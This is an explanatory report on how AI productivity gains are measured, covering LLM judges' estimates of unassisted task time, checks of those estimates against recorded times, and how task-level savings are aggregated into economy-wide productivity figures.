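Epoch AI collected 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026. They came from about 500 accounts, but the main analysis covers 41 core contributors who had permission to change the repository directly. The researchers excluded automated accounts and six pull requests that brought in code written elsewhere or restored code that had already been counted.

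Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimate how long each pull request would have taken without AI, then used the median of the three estimates. The models were given the pull request's title and description, the number of lines changed in each file, its commit messages (notes attached to the saved steps of the work) and a sample of the changed code. The prompt included a warning not to go by length, since a 500-line renaming can be quick and a 60-line change to delicate logic can take a day.

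Merged code doesn't record how long the contributor worked, so Epoch AI couldn't calculate a time savings factor. Instead, the researchers added up the estimated hours each contributor's work would have taken without AI on each day, and looked for days with more work than a person could do by hand. A day with 24 unassisted hours implies a factor of at least 3 if the engineer worked eight hours. It implies some saving however long they worked, provided that the estimate is right and the work was done that day.

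| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with at least 12 unassisted hours | Days with at least 24 unassisted hours (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% (0.7–5.8%) |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% (0.3–1.8%) |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% (0.5–2.0%) |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% (4.1–6.5%) |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% (6.8–9.9%) |

The headline comparison is between 2% in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% a year later. The 2% is a weak starting point because it represents two days out of 101. The share was about 1% in the next two quarters, which have far more data, so most of the evidence for growth comes from the rise between late 2025 and mid-2026. The intervals are probably too narrow because Epoch AI treated every contributor-day as independent, although the same 41 people appear repeatedly and a few very productive ones could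 account for many of the long days.

Commit dates are another source of error, because Epoch AI spreads the hours for a pull request evenly over the days on which its author made commits. A 30-hour change with commits on three days adds 10 hours to each. If all the commits fall on one day, that day gets all 30 hours. An engineer who wrote code by hand all week and committed it on Friday could therefore appear to have done the whole week's work in one day. Epoch AI has no independent record of working time to check the dates against.

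The exact threshold depends heavily on the judges. For the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimates are twice too high, the 24-hour days are really 12-hour days, which an energetic engineer could manage without AI. The trend would still hold if this error were constant, but it would be less reliable if the code itself changed. If agents write more tests and longer code than people do, the hours needed to reproduce the project exactly will rise as agents write more of it, even if Codex users gain nothing from the additional lines. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

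### What transcripts and merged code can show

The two records cover different parts of an engineer's work.

| | Agent transcripts | Merged code |
|---|---|---|
| Time the person spent | Partly, from typed messages | Not recorded |
| Failed and abandoned attempts | Included, so the judge has to recognise them | Mostly absent |
| Investigations, explanations and other work without code | Included | Absent |
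| Whether the project accepted the result | Often unclear | Known |
| Code written by hand or with another AI tool | Absent | Included |
| Who can repeat the analysis | Whoever holds the transcripts | Anyone, for a public project |

Merged code is better evidence than a transcript that somebody wanted the output, because a judge reading a transcript may count code that the user threw away an hour later. However, transcripts connect the work to AI directly. Merged code is weaker evidence about AI because it mixes agents' work with code that people wrote themselves, and a team could merge more code by working longer hours.

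*SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses coding-agent sessions from real users, provides two measures of this gap. Coding efficiency is the share of the lines an agent wrote that reach the final commit. The survival rate is the share that the user kept unchanged, excluding lines the agent itself replaced. If an agent writes 400 lines and replaces 150 of them, and the user keeps 200 of the remaining 250, coding efficiency is 50% and the survival rate is 80%. Researchers with access to both transcripts and commits could use such measures to correct a transcript estimate for discarded code.

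Unassisted time is also harder to estimate without the rest of the session. For *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, asked 126 users how long 258 completed sessions would have taken them without Devin. Estimates from a judge that saw the full session, including the user's messages and the agent's investigations, explained 54% of the variation in the users' answers (on a logarithmic scale). The number of lines changed explained only 27% in the smaller set of sessions for which Cognition had line counts. A judge that saw only the agent's edits did better than the line counts but worse than the judge with the full session. METR found that one staff member's daily lines of committed code explained about 46% of the variation in estimated unassisted time.

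This makes sense for debugging, where an engineer may search for hours and then change two lines. A judge that sees only the two lines has to guess how long the search took. The pull request's description may help, but Epoch AI points out that METR's checks of its judge don't apply to a judge that reads merged code.

Coding-agent transcripts and merged code don't record colleagues' time, including the hours reviewers spend on a change. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that after firms adopted AI agents, code review took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

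### AI companies' own transcripts

Cognition's system is the closest commercial equivalent to METR's analysis, and it now runs for the company's customers. The system discards a session that produced pull requests if none were merged. Among sessions without pull requests, a classifier removes those in which Devin made no meaningful progress, for instance because it lacked access to something it needed.

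Cognition also changed what its judge counts. If the user supplied a finished plan, the judge counts only the time to carry it out, whereas METR's judge can count an approved plan as part of the output. If the user was clearly new to the codebase, Cognition's judge adds the time a person would have needed to get familiar with it. The resulting "productive engineering hours" estimate unassisted time, not time saved, because Cognition doesn't subtract the time users spent instructing Devin and checking its work. Cognition also has a commercial interest in a high figure, although several of its rules lower the estimate.

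OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use agents than about how much time the agents save. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human labour. This figure measures how long the agents run, so it would rise if they became slower or repeated themselves more often. Counts of merged code have a similar limitation. Kwa notes that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but this measures the volume of code, not how long it would take to write.

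OpenAI also uses a classifier to decide whether agents succeeded at researchers' tasks, and groups the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so it would be wrong to assume that each task took the researcher only one request.

Agents have since needed less help, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed without human intervention rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, and the share of two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increase may not be purely a gain in ability.

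Larger samples suggest that the habits of METR's staff member A are spreading. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex users by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold. These task lengths are estimates for what users requested, so they include tasks at which the agent may have failed. To turn them into time savings, OpenAI would also need to measure how long users spent on each task, and the logs record this less well than any other quantity when someone runs several agents.

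## Checking the time estimates against real times

All the time savings factors above depend on an LLM judge's estimate of unassisted time. The estimate can be good in one respect and poor in another, so it helps to test three properties separately:

- **Self-agreement:** the estimate stays about the same when the wording of the prompt or the choice of model changes.
- **Ranking:** tasks that really take longer get higher estimates.
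- **Level:** the number of hours is right.

If three tasks take people 1, 2 and 4 hours, a judge that always estimates 3, 6 and 12 hours is consistent and ranks the tasks correctly, but its estimates are three times too high, and so is any time savings factor calculated from them.

Most of the published checks are correlations, which can't detect this kind of error. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. A rank correlation uses only the order of the tasks. A log correlation uses the logarithms of the times, so the step from 1 hour to 2 counts as much as the step from 10 to 20. The judge in the example would have a correlation of 1 on both measures.

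### Agreement between prompts and between models

To test whether the judge's estimates were consistent, Anthropic reworded its unassisted-time prompt in several ways and ran each version on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share. One version asked about an "employee with appropriate skills", another about a "skilled professional". The log correlations between versions were 0.89 to 0.93, so wording had little effect on which conversations received long time estimates. These correlations don't show whether one wording produced consistently longer estimates.

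The three models that judged Epoch AI's pull requests agreed closely on which changes were bigger, with a log correlation of 0.95 to 0.98 between any two. They agreed less on the number of hours. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so at least one of those two must be wrong by a factor of about 1.6 or more, whatever the true time is.

Giving the judge models more thinking time or more information changed their estimates little. On 20 randomly chosen pull requests, Epoch AI found that a high thinking setting changed the median estimate by 10.1% and moved only one pull request into a different size band, from 5.5 hours to 6.0. When the models also had file-reading tools and the complete code change, instead of a sample of it, the median further change was 0%. The estimates are therefore stable, but they can still be wrong. The three models probably learned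 from much of the same text, so they may share the same mistakes.

### Ranking real software tasks

Anthropic's other test used recorded times from JIRA, a tool in which software teams describe tasks as "tickets" and can log the hours they spend on them. Anthropic took 1,000 tickets from open-source projects, each with a developer's time estimate and the actual time spent, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate each one.

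| Who estimated | Information available | Rank correlation with actual time | Log correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The ticket, the codebase and experience of similar tasks | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | The ticket's title and description | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude with ten examples | The same, plus ten other tasks with their actual times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic concludes that Claude's estimates are only slightly less informative than the developers' own. The rank correlations support this, but the gap is wider on the log scale. Based on the squared log correlations, the developers' estimates explain about 45% of the variation in actual times, and Claude's explain about 21%. The ten examples made the ranking slightly worse and the log correlation slightly better, so they didn't make up for Claude's lack of knowledge of the codebase.

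The judge may do better on chats than it did on tickets. In the ticket test, Claude had to predict the time from a short description, whereas a judge reading a chat or a transcript can see the finished work. Claude also had to give only a number for each ticket, while for chats it writes a few sentences of reasoning first. While preparing its January 2026 report, Anthropic found that step-by-step reasoning substantially improved its time estimates.

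However, we can't learn from software tickets how well Claude estimates the time to plan a lesson or draft a contract, and Anthropic has no recorded times for those tasks. It also reports no test of its estimates of assisted time, the other half of the ratio, against recorded times. In the January report, Anthropic describes its measures as directionally accurate and warns readers not to treat any of them as exact.

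Shape of Code's *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research* (2026) argues that a model would need a lot of training data to learn to estimate how long software tasks take, and that each example would have to include a description of the task, the source code before the work began, the actual time taken and the developers' skill level. Public datasets are small and usually lack some of this information. Many contain only estimated times, and some researchers train a model on human estimates and then score it by how closely it matches them, without using any actual times.

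### Human labels are guesses too

METR's check of its judge also relies on human estimates. Four staff members estimated how long the work in 26 of their own transcripts would have taken without AI, and one staff member estimated another 8 from the resulting pull requests and issues alone. The judge's estimates had a log correlation of 0.83 with these 34 human estimates and were on average within a factor of 2 to 3 of them, with a few larger misses.

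METR notes that its correlation of 0.83 is higher than both log correlations in Anthropic's ticket test, but the two results aren't comparable. Anthropic compared estimates with recorded times, while METR compared a model's guesses with people's guesses about work that nobody did by hand. A model can closely match people's guesses and share their errors. Correlations also tend to be higher when a sample mixes very short and very long tasks, because a twofold error lowers the correlation less when tasks range from five minutes to 50 hours.

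People are not very accurate at estimating how long tasks take either. According to Shape of Code, for software tasks of a few hours, 33% of human estimates are accurate, 66% are within a factor of 2 and 95% are within a factor of 4. If a task takes one hour, a person guesses two and the judge answers five, the judge's answer is 2.5 times the person's label but five times the real time. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

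*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) had professionals build financial models in spreadsheets and recorded how long they took. A finance professional who helped design the tasks had estimated the times beforehand.

| Type of financial model | Estimated hours | Actual hours for two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Three-statement | 13–16 | 35 and 35 |
| Merger | 12–16 | 17 and 20 |
| Leveraged buyout | 11–15 | 19 and 21 |
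| Lender | 10–12 | 6.5 and 7.5 |
| Discounted cash flow | 8–10 | 11 and 11 |

The average estimate was 12.5 hours and the average actual time was 18.3 hours, so the estimates were about a third too low. They also covered too narrow a range. Krumdick and colleagues think the estimates reflect the time an efficient analyst would need for a familiar routine, while the real analysts had to follow unfamiliar grading rules. The analysts built the lender models quickly partly because they had just built the similar buyout models. In APEX-Agents, another benchmark that Krumdick and colleagues list, the average estimate was too high, at 1.8 hours against an actual 1.4.

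This makes it hard to say whether the estimates from METR's judge, which were usually longer than the staff's, are too high. If METR's staff underestimated as much as the finance professional did, a judge whose estimates were about 50% above their labels would be right. METR does have other reasons to suspect overestimates, but 34 guesses can't settle the question. METR also didn't separately check whether the judge correctly identified which requests had succeeded.

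Even a measured time depends on who does the work. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times come mostly from people who attempted the same tasks as the AI agents. METR thinks these times are probably longer than an expert would need in their own job, because the people it timed had much less context. A judge adjusted to match these times would probably overestimate the time needed by an engineer who already knows the project.

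### Why correct ranking is not enough

In the ticket test, Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, so its estimates covered a narrower range than the real times. Overall, its estimates were more often too high than too low.

Suppose a task takes 15 minutes without AI and 6 minutes with it, so the true time savings factor is 2.5. If the judge estimates the unassisted time at 30 minutes, the factor becomes 5, and the share of time saved rises from 60% to 80%.

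The next table extends this example to longer tasks. AI makes the person 2.5 times as fast on all of them, and the judge's estimate is the square root of the real time, with both measured in hours.

| Real unassisted time | Judge's estimate | Assisted time | True factor | Estimated factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 24 minutes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
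| 4 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour 36 minutes | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 16 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours 24 minutes | 2.5 | 0.6 |

This judge ranks the tasks perfectly, and the log correlation between its estimates and the real times is 1. But its estimates make AI appear to help a great deal with the shortest task and to slow the person down on the longest. The errors don't cancel out in the total, because the longest task dominates the sum. The real unassisted times add up to 21.25 hours and the estimates to 7.5. If the sample were mostly 15-minute tasks, the estimated total would be too high.

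Real compression is probably milder than this, but it affects how we should read the chat study. Anthropic notes that task lengths may differ more between occupations than its estimates show. The estimated savings on short chats may also be too high, since Claude tends to overestimate how long short tasks take without AI.

Estimates based on little information are likely to be somewhat compressed. Two tickets might both read "fix login error" even though one takes 20 minutes and the other ten hours. Someone who sees only the text can't tell them apart, so a sensible guess for both is somewhere in between. Estimates based on the whole session should be less compressed, but neither Anthropic nor METR has tested that against recorded times.

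Newer models show similar errors. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate human times from task descriptions, with reference points for easy and hard tasks in the prompt. They compared the estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with rough time bands that human annotators had assigned, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The estimates covered too narrow a range and separated the longer tasks poorly.

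On Cybench, a set of security challenges from competitions, both models ranked the tasks by length roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. The recorded time for each challenge is how long the first successful team took. A typical expert would need longer than the fastest team, so this comparison may overstate the models' errors.

Liu and colleagues got better results by inferring each task's difficulty from which AI models could solve it, instead of asking a model for a time. They then converted difficulty into hours using tasks for which METR had human times. On Cybench, 92.3% of these predictions were within a factor of 2 of the recorded time. Researchers would struggle to apply this method to usage logs, because they would need many models to attempt each logged task and a reliable way to check the results.

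Models also misjudge their own speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models how long they would take on a task, and the median estimates from leading models were 4 to 6 times too long. One small model, OLMo3-7B, estimated 1.79 times the real duration for easy tasks and 0.39 times for very hard ones. This is weak evidence about estimates of human time, but the small model's errors follow the same compressed pattern.

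### Which conclusions survive which errors

How much a wrong estimate matters depends on what a researcher wants to conclude from it.

| Error in the judge's estimates | Comparing types of work | Trend over time | Hours and time savings factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors on single tasks | Reliable with enough tasks | Reliable with enough tasks | Medians hold up better than totals |
| All estimates wrong by the same factor | Ratios stay correct | Growth rate stays correct | Wrong by that factor |
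| Compression | Order stays correct, but differences look too small | Growth in task length looks too slow | Too high for short tasks and too low for long ones |
| Errors that differ between types of work or periods | Can be reversed | Can be reversed | Wrong by varying amounts |

Random errors do not cancel out in a total if estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor. Suppose a judge is equally likely to answer 1 hour or 4 hours for a 2-hour task. Each answer is off by a factor of 2, but the average answer is 2.5 hours, so a total over many such tasks would be 25% too high, however large the sample.

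An error that multiplies all estimates by the same factor matters less for comparisons. METR's best estimates of time savings for its seven staff range from 2.1x to 11.6x. If the judge's times were all twice as long as the real times, the true range would be about 1.1x to 5.8x. The staff would stay in the same order, but the person with the lowest estimate would have saved almost no time by using AI. METR treats the individual factors as approximate and claims only that they can help distinguish savings of 1x, 10x and 100x.

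Human forecasts can be useful for the same reason. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR's randomised trial, used developers' forecasts of how long each task would take without AI to adjust for task difficulty, even though the same developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. The adjustment would have worked equally well if every forecast had been half the real time.

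*WeirdML time horizons*, an analysis of a machine-learning benchmark, shows how a trend can hold even when the time estimates behind it are much too high or too low overall. It estimates how quickly AI models' time horizons are growing. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Four language models estimated the human times, and their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of 10. The author's own guesses for three tasks were 3 to 8 times lower than the models' estimates.

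Adjusting the estimates to match the author's guesses made the time horizons about 3 to 8 times shorter, but their doubling time rose only from 4.8 to 5.7 months. The doubling time rose because the correction was larger for harder tasks. Nobody had timed people on these tasks, so both sets of figures could be wrong. Still, the choice of whose guesses to use affects the growth rate much less than it affects the length of the horizons.

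Trends become unreliable if the model judging the time changes between measurements. The estimates from the models Epoch AI used often differed by a factor of 2.5, so a researcher who used the lowest-estimating model one year and the highest the next could report a large gain when nothing had changed. Epoch AI avoids this by having the same three models judge every quarter's code. Even then, the trend can be misleading if the work changes, as it may when agents write longer code.

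To correct the level of the estimates, researchers need recorded times for similar work that people did without AI. Suppose the engineer's company has such records, and the judge's estimates for that work total 1.25 times the recorded hours. If the same error applies to the engineer's logs, the 45 hours of unassisted time in the example week become 45 ÷ 1.25 = 36 hours. Assisted time stays at 12 hours, so the time savings factor falls from 3.75 to 3 and the hours saved fall from 33 to 24.

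## Adding task savings up to a workforce or an economy

Even with accurate time savings factors, researchers have to decide how much weight to give each task and what to assume people do with the hours they save. Either choice can change the total by a factor of two or more.

### Averaging percentages and adding up hours

Suppose somebody does ten tasks with AI. Nine are short pieces of writing that take six minutes each instead of an hour. The tenth is an analysis that takes 15 hours instead of 20.

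| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine short tasks | 9 | 0.9 | 90% each |
| One long task | 20 | 15 | 25% |
| Total | 29 | 15.9 | 45% |

The total time falls from 29 hours to 15.9, a saving of 45%, which makes the work 1.8 times as fast. The ten percentage savings average 83.5%, which would make the work six times as fast if that average applied to the total time.

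Weighting by hours raises the figure when AI saves a larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones, and lowers it when the share is smaller. Appel and colleagues found a ratio of 12 for chats, which amounts to saving 92% of total hours, compared with a typical saving of 80% in Anthropic's first study.

Neither average describes a workforce, because both cover only the work people brought to Claude and weight each task by how often they brought it. Fixing software bugs makes up 6% of chats but a much smaller share of the work Americans do. To estimate the effect on the US economy, Anthropic had to replace the chat counts with weights from the labour market.

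### Weighting each task by its share of the wage bill

The weight that Anthropic gives a task is the product of two numbers:

- the occupation's share of the US wage bill (the number of people in it times their average wage, divided by the same total for all occupations)
- the share of their working time that people in the occupation spend on the task

Wages and employment come from government data, and the time shares are Claude's estimates. Anthropic gave Claude a list of every O*NET task in an occupation and asked how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each. The hours didn't have to add up to 40, because Anthropic rescaled them afterwards. By these estimates, programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs. If programmers earned 1% of all wages, writing and maintaining code would have a weight of 0.23%.

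Claude therefore supplies the time shares as well as both time estimates. Anthropic describes the shares as approximate. An error in a task's share changes its contribution to the result proportionally, so if programmers spent half as much time writing code as Claude estimates, that task's contribution would also halve.

### Hulten's theorem

Anthropic adds up the weighted savings using Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, when one activity becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by the size of the improvement times the activity's share of total costs.

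If a workforce works 100 hours, all at the same wage, and spends 10 of them writing reports, then cutting the time reports take by 1% frees 0.1 hours, or 0.1% of the total. Output rises by about 0.1% if people use that time for other work worth their wage. It hardly matters which other work they do, because the amount of time is so small.

A factor of 5 is a very large change, so Anthropic treats it as a long series of small ones and gives each the same weight. The sum of all those small steps is a logarithm:

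gain in output per hour (in logarithms) = sum over all tasks of [share of wage bill × ln(time savings factor)]

A task that AI doesn't speed up has a factor of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, it adds nothing. Anthropic also enters zero for every task that did not appear in its sample.

If the workforce above writes reports five times as fast, the formula gives 0.10 × ln 5 = 0.10 × 1.61 = 0.161. This is a 17.5% increase in output after converting back from logarithms.

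The 17.5% gain is about twice the gain from the saved hours alone. At a factor of 5, the ten hours of report-writing shrink to two, so the old work takes 92 hours instead of 100, and the workforce could do 100 ÷ 92 = 1.087 times as much of everything. The logarithm gives a larger answer because it keeps the weight on reports at 10% throughout, which assumes that people still spend 10 hours on reports and write five times as many. About half of the 17.5% is the value of the additional reports, which is a real gain only if somebody wants them.

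### How Anthropic gets to 1.8% a year

METR reconstructs Anthropic's total from two numbers. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of the wage bill, and Claude cuts the time for those tasks by 80%, or a factor of 5.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on tasks done with Claude | ln 5 | 1.61 |
| Weighted by share of the wage bill | 0.11 × 1.61 | 0.177, or 17 to 18% |
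| Spread over ten years | 0.177 ÷ 10 | about 1.8% a year |
| Total factor productivity | 1.8% × 0.64 | about 1.1% a year |

*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), a draft written at METR, contains an earlier reconstruction. It multiplies a task share of around 25% by the 80% of time saved to get 20%. The totals are similar, but a 25% share in the logarithmic formula would give 4% a year, so the 11% share fits Anthropic's published result much better.

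Wages are about 64% of national income, and the rest goes to the owners of buildings, machines and other capital. Saving working time doesn't make the machines more productive, so total factor productivity rises only 64% as much as labour productivity. Anthropic gets the full 1.8% for labour productivity by assuming that companies invest more in response, so that capital grows in line with output.

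The estimated 1.8 percentage points a year would be added to the growth that would have happened anyway. US labour productivity has grown by 1.8% a year since 2019 and by 2.1% a year since 1947, so the estimate implies that the recent rate would roughly double.

Much of the gain comes from a few occupations. Software developers contribute 19% of it, general and operations managers about 6%, market research and marketing specialists 5%, customer service representatives 4% and secondary school teachers 3%. Restaurants, construction, retail and healthcare delivery contribute little, mostly because few of their tasks appear in the sample.

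### What the estimate assumes

Anthropic presents the 1.8% annual gain as an exercise, not a prediction, and several of its assumptions are unrealistic. One is that within ten years everyone in the US workforce will use AI for every task that appeared in the sample. If only 40% of that work were done with AI by then, the gain would be about 0.7 percentage points a year. The annual figure also depends on the choice of ten years. If the same total gain were spread over five years, it would be about 3.6% a year, with no further gain after that.

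The calculation also holds AI models and people's skill at using them fixed at their 2025 level. This lowers the estimate, and Anthropic suggests that it could become an approximate lower bound as models improve. The models and the way people use them have already changed a great deal. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users, and close to 6 in 10 expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work in a year than it could then. More than a third thought it would be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks. Claude users are a poor guide to the whole workforce, since about 30% of the respondents have computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers. Still, assuming ten years without progress looks far too cautious. The calculation also leaves out the reorganisation of companies around AI and any speedup of innovation, which Anthropic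 considers the main engine of growth.

The estimate also depends on which rare tasks are counted. When Appel and colleagues repeated the calculation with a million conversations instead of 100,000, many more tasks met the 15-conversation minimum set for privacy. Counting all of them would have raised the estimate from 1.8 to about 5 percentage points a year, although neither Claude nor its users had changed much. They instead counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations, a cutoff they chose because it reproduces the earlier 1.8.

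The second study therefore can't independently confirm the first, but it shows how much the result depends on the cutoff. Once a task passes the cutoff, the formula applies its time savings to everyone in the occupation who does that task, whether it came up 200 times in a million chats or 60,000 times. If the typical factor is 5, a gain of 5 points a year corresponds to tasks making up about 31% of the wage bill instead of 11%. It is hard to say which share is closer to the truth. A task may be rare in chats because AI is little use for it, because few people have the job, or because the people who have the job haven't tried using AI for it. The formula also requires the chats to be typical of all the times people do the task at work, which is doubtful because people choose what to bring to Claude.

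### How easily one task can replace another

The assumption economists can vary most neatly is that people keep spending the same share of their time on a task after AI speeds it up. They vary it using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. If the time needed to do a given amount of one kind of work falls by 1% relative to other work, the elasticity is the percentage by which people do more of it, also relative to other work.

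For a task that becomes five times as fast, different elasticities have these effects:

| Elasticity | Amount of the faster task, relative to other work | Share of time spent on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Falls |
| 1 | 5 times as much | Unchanged |
| 2 | 25 times as much | Rises |

A home inspector is close to the first row. AI can help write the reports, but every report still needs a visit to a house, so faster writing doesn't lead to many more reports. Anthropic uses this example to explain bottlenecks, which are tasks that AI doesn't speed up and that come to take up more of the working week. A marketing team that can reach customers either by phone or with written campaigns is closer to the last row. If AI lets the team write campaigns five times as fast, the team may largely stop phoning.

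Cunningham gives a formula for the total gain. If s is the share of time a person spent on the task before AI, f is the time savings factor and σ (sigma) is the elasticity, then

output with AI ÷ output before AI = ((1 − s) + s × f^(σ − 1))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

The exponent would require dividing by zero when the elasticity σ is exactly 1, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches f^s, which is Anthropic's formula. When σ is 0, the result is 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ f), which is the old hours divided by the hours the same work takes now. The general formula assumes that people divide their time sensibly between the two kinds of work.

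Cunningham's results for three sizes of speedup make it clear why Hulten's theorem strictly holds only for small changes:

| Elasticity | 1.1x on half of all work | 2x on a tenth | 5x on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 5.3% | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 6.1% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 7.2% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% |

When AI makes people 10% faster at half of their work, the gain is about 5% whatever the elasticity. When it makes them five times as fast at a tenth of their work, the gain ranges from 8.7% to 40%, depending on the elasticity. Anthropic's case closely resembles the last column, so the choice of elasticity affects the result about as much as all the time estimates combined.

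Appel and colleagues recalculated Anthropic's estimate for a range of elasticities. They varied only how tasks combine within an occupation and still used Hulten's theorem to add up the occupations.

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain based on Claude.ai chats (points a year) | Gain based on API records (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

These figures have not been reduced to account for tasks at which Claude fails. At an elasticity of 1, the API and chat data give the same result because API use covers fewer tasks and occupations but has larger estimated savings on them. The API figures are also more sensitive to the elasticity, because large savings on a few tasks leave more of each job as a bottleneck but also more to gain if workers can specialise.

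The label 0.5 is a little misleading here, because the formula Appel and colleagues describe is equivalent to keeping the hours spent on each task fixed. Cunningham's formula lets people move hours to where they are most useful, so the figures Appel and colleagues give for an elasticity of 0.5 match what his formula gives for an elasticity of zero. For people who can rearrange their time, a gain of 0.7 to 0.9 points is the worst case, and a true elasticity of 0.5 would reduce the gain by less.

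Appel and colleagues don't try to measure the elasticity. Cunningham guesses that AI-assisted tasks and other tasks are mostly substitutes, with an elasticity above 1, but he warns against using any single number when the savings are large. People may want twice as many data visualisations but have no use for fifty times as many. For large savings, the right calculation needs the whole demand curve, or how much of the task people would do at each possible speed, which can't be estimated from a sample of chats taken at one moment.

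### Why other estimates are lower

Daron Acemoglu published one of the best-known estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Anthropic took its method of aggregation from this paper, but Acemoglu's estimate is lower, at only about 0.1 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year. OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief reached a figure between the two in *Miracle or Myth* (2024). They estimated that over ten years AI would add 0.4 to 0.9 points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States, or 0.25 to 0.6 points to total factor productivity growth.

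All three start from savings on single tasks, so it is possible to see where they part ways.

| | Acemoglu | OECD (2024) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can speed up | About 20% of tasks | Varies by sector | About 11% of the wage bill |
| Gain on that work | Labour costs fall by 27% | 30% more output | 5 times the output per hour |
| Adoption after ten years | 23% | 23% or 40% | 100% |
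| Labour productivity, points a year | 0.1 | 0.4–0.9 | 1.8 |

For each sector, the OECD economists multiply the gain per task by the share of tasks exposed to AI and the share of firms that adopt it. If the gain per task is 30%, half of the sector's tasks are exposed and 23% of firms use AI, the sector becomes 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.23 = 3.5% more productive over ten years. With 80% exposure and 40% adoption, the gain is 9.6%. The exposure figures come from ratings of whether a language model could make each O*NET task significantly faster, so a task can count as exposed even if no one has used AI for it.

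Anthropic's estimate is higher than these mainly because it uses a larger gain per task. The OECD's 30% comes from experiments, and 30% more output in the same time means a time savings factor of only 1.3. In Anthropic's formula, replacing ln 5 with ln 1.3 cuts the estimate from 1.8 points a year to about 0.3. Also cutting adoption from 100% to 40% brings it to about 0.1, the same as Acemoglu's. The OECD gets a higher estimate mainly because it counts far more work as exposed. It also treats the 30% as a gain for labour and capital together, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a computer and a desk.

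The disagreement is therefore largely about whether Claude's time estimates or the experiments come closer to the time AI saves people at work. The experiments measured real times, but many used models now several generations old. Claude's estimates are for newer models, but they probably miss some of the work people do outside the chat.

The economy-wide gain also depends on how many firms adopt AI, and that number depends on what counts as adoption. A later study, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), counts only firms that use AI regularly in their core business, which excludes an employee who occasionally drafts an email with it. It projects that adoption in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom will reach 30% by 2034 if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, and about 60% if it spreads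 as fast as mobile phones. For those two countries, it estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth. The estimate for Italy and Japan is 0.2 to 0.8 points, because they have lower adoption and fewer people in finance, software and professional services. For comparison, information technology added about 1 to 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth during the 1990s boom.

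The OECD studies also consider substitution, but between sectors rather than between the tasks in a job. When a sector becomes more productive, its prices fall, and if customers don't buy much more, it shrinks as a share of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's growth disease. In a presentation of *Miracle or Myth*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) show that productivity in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, yet the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. A calculation that held its share at 2.2% would have overstated the contribution of the later gains. The same could happen to legal services or software if AI makes them much cheaper and customers don't buy much more of them. This is some evidence against assuming that shares stay constant, although an industry is much broader than a task, and workers may find it easier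 to switch between tasks than customers do to switch between industries.

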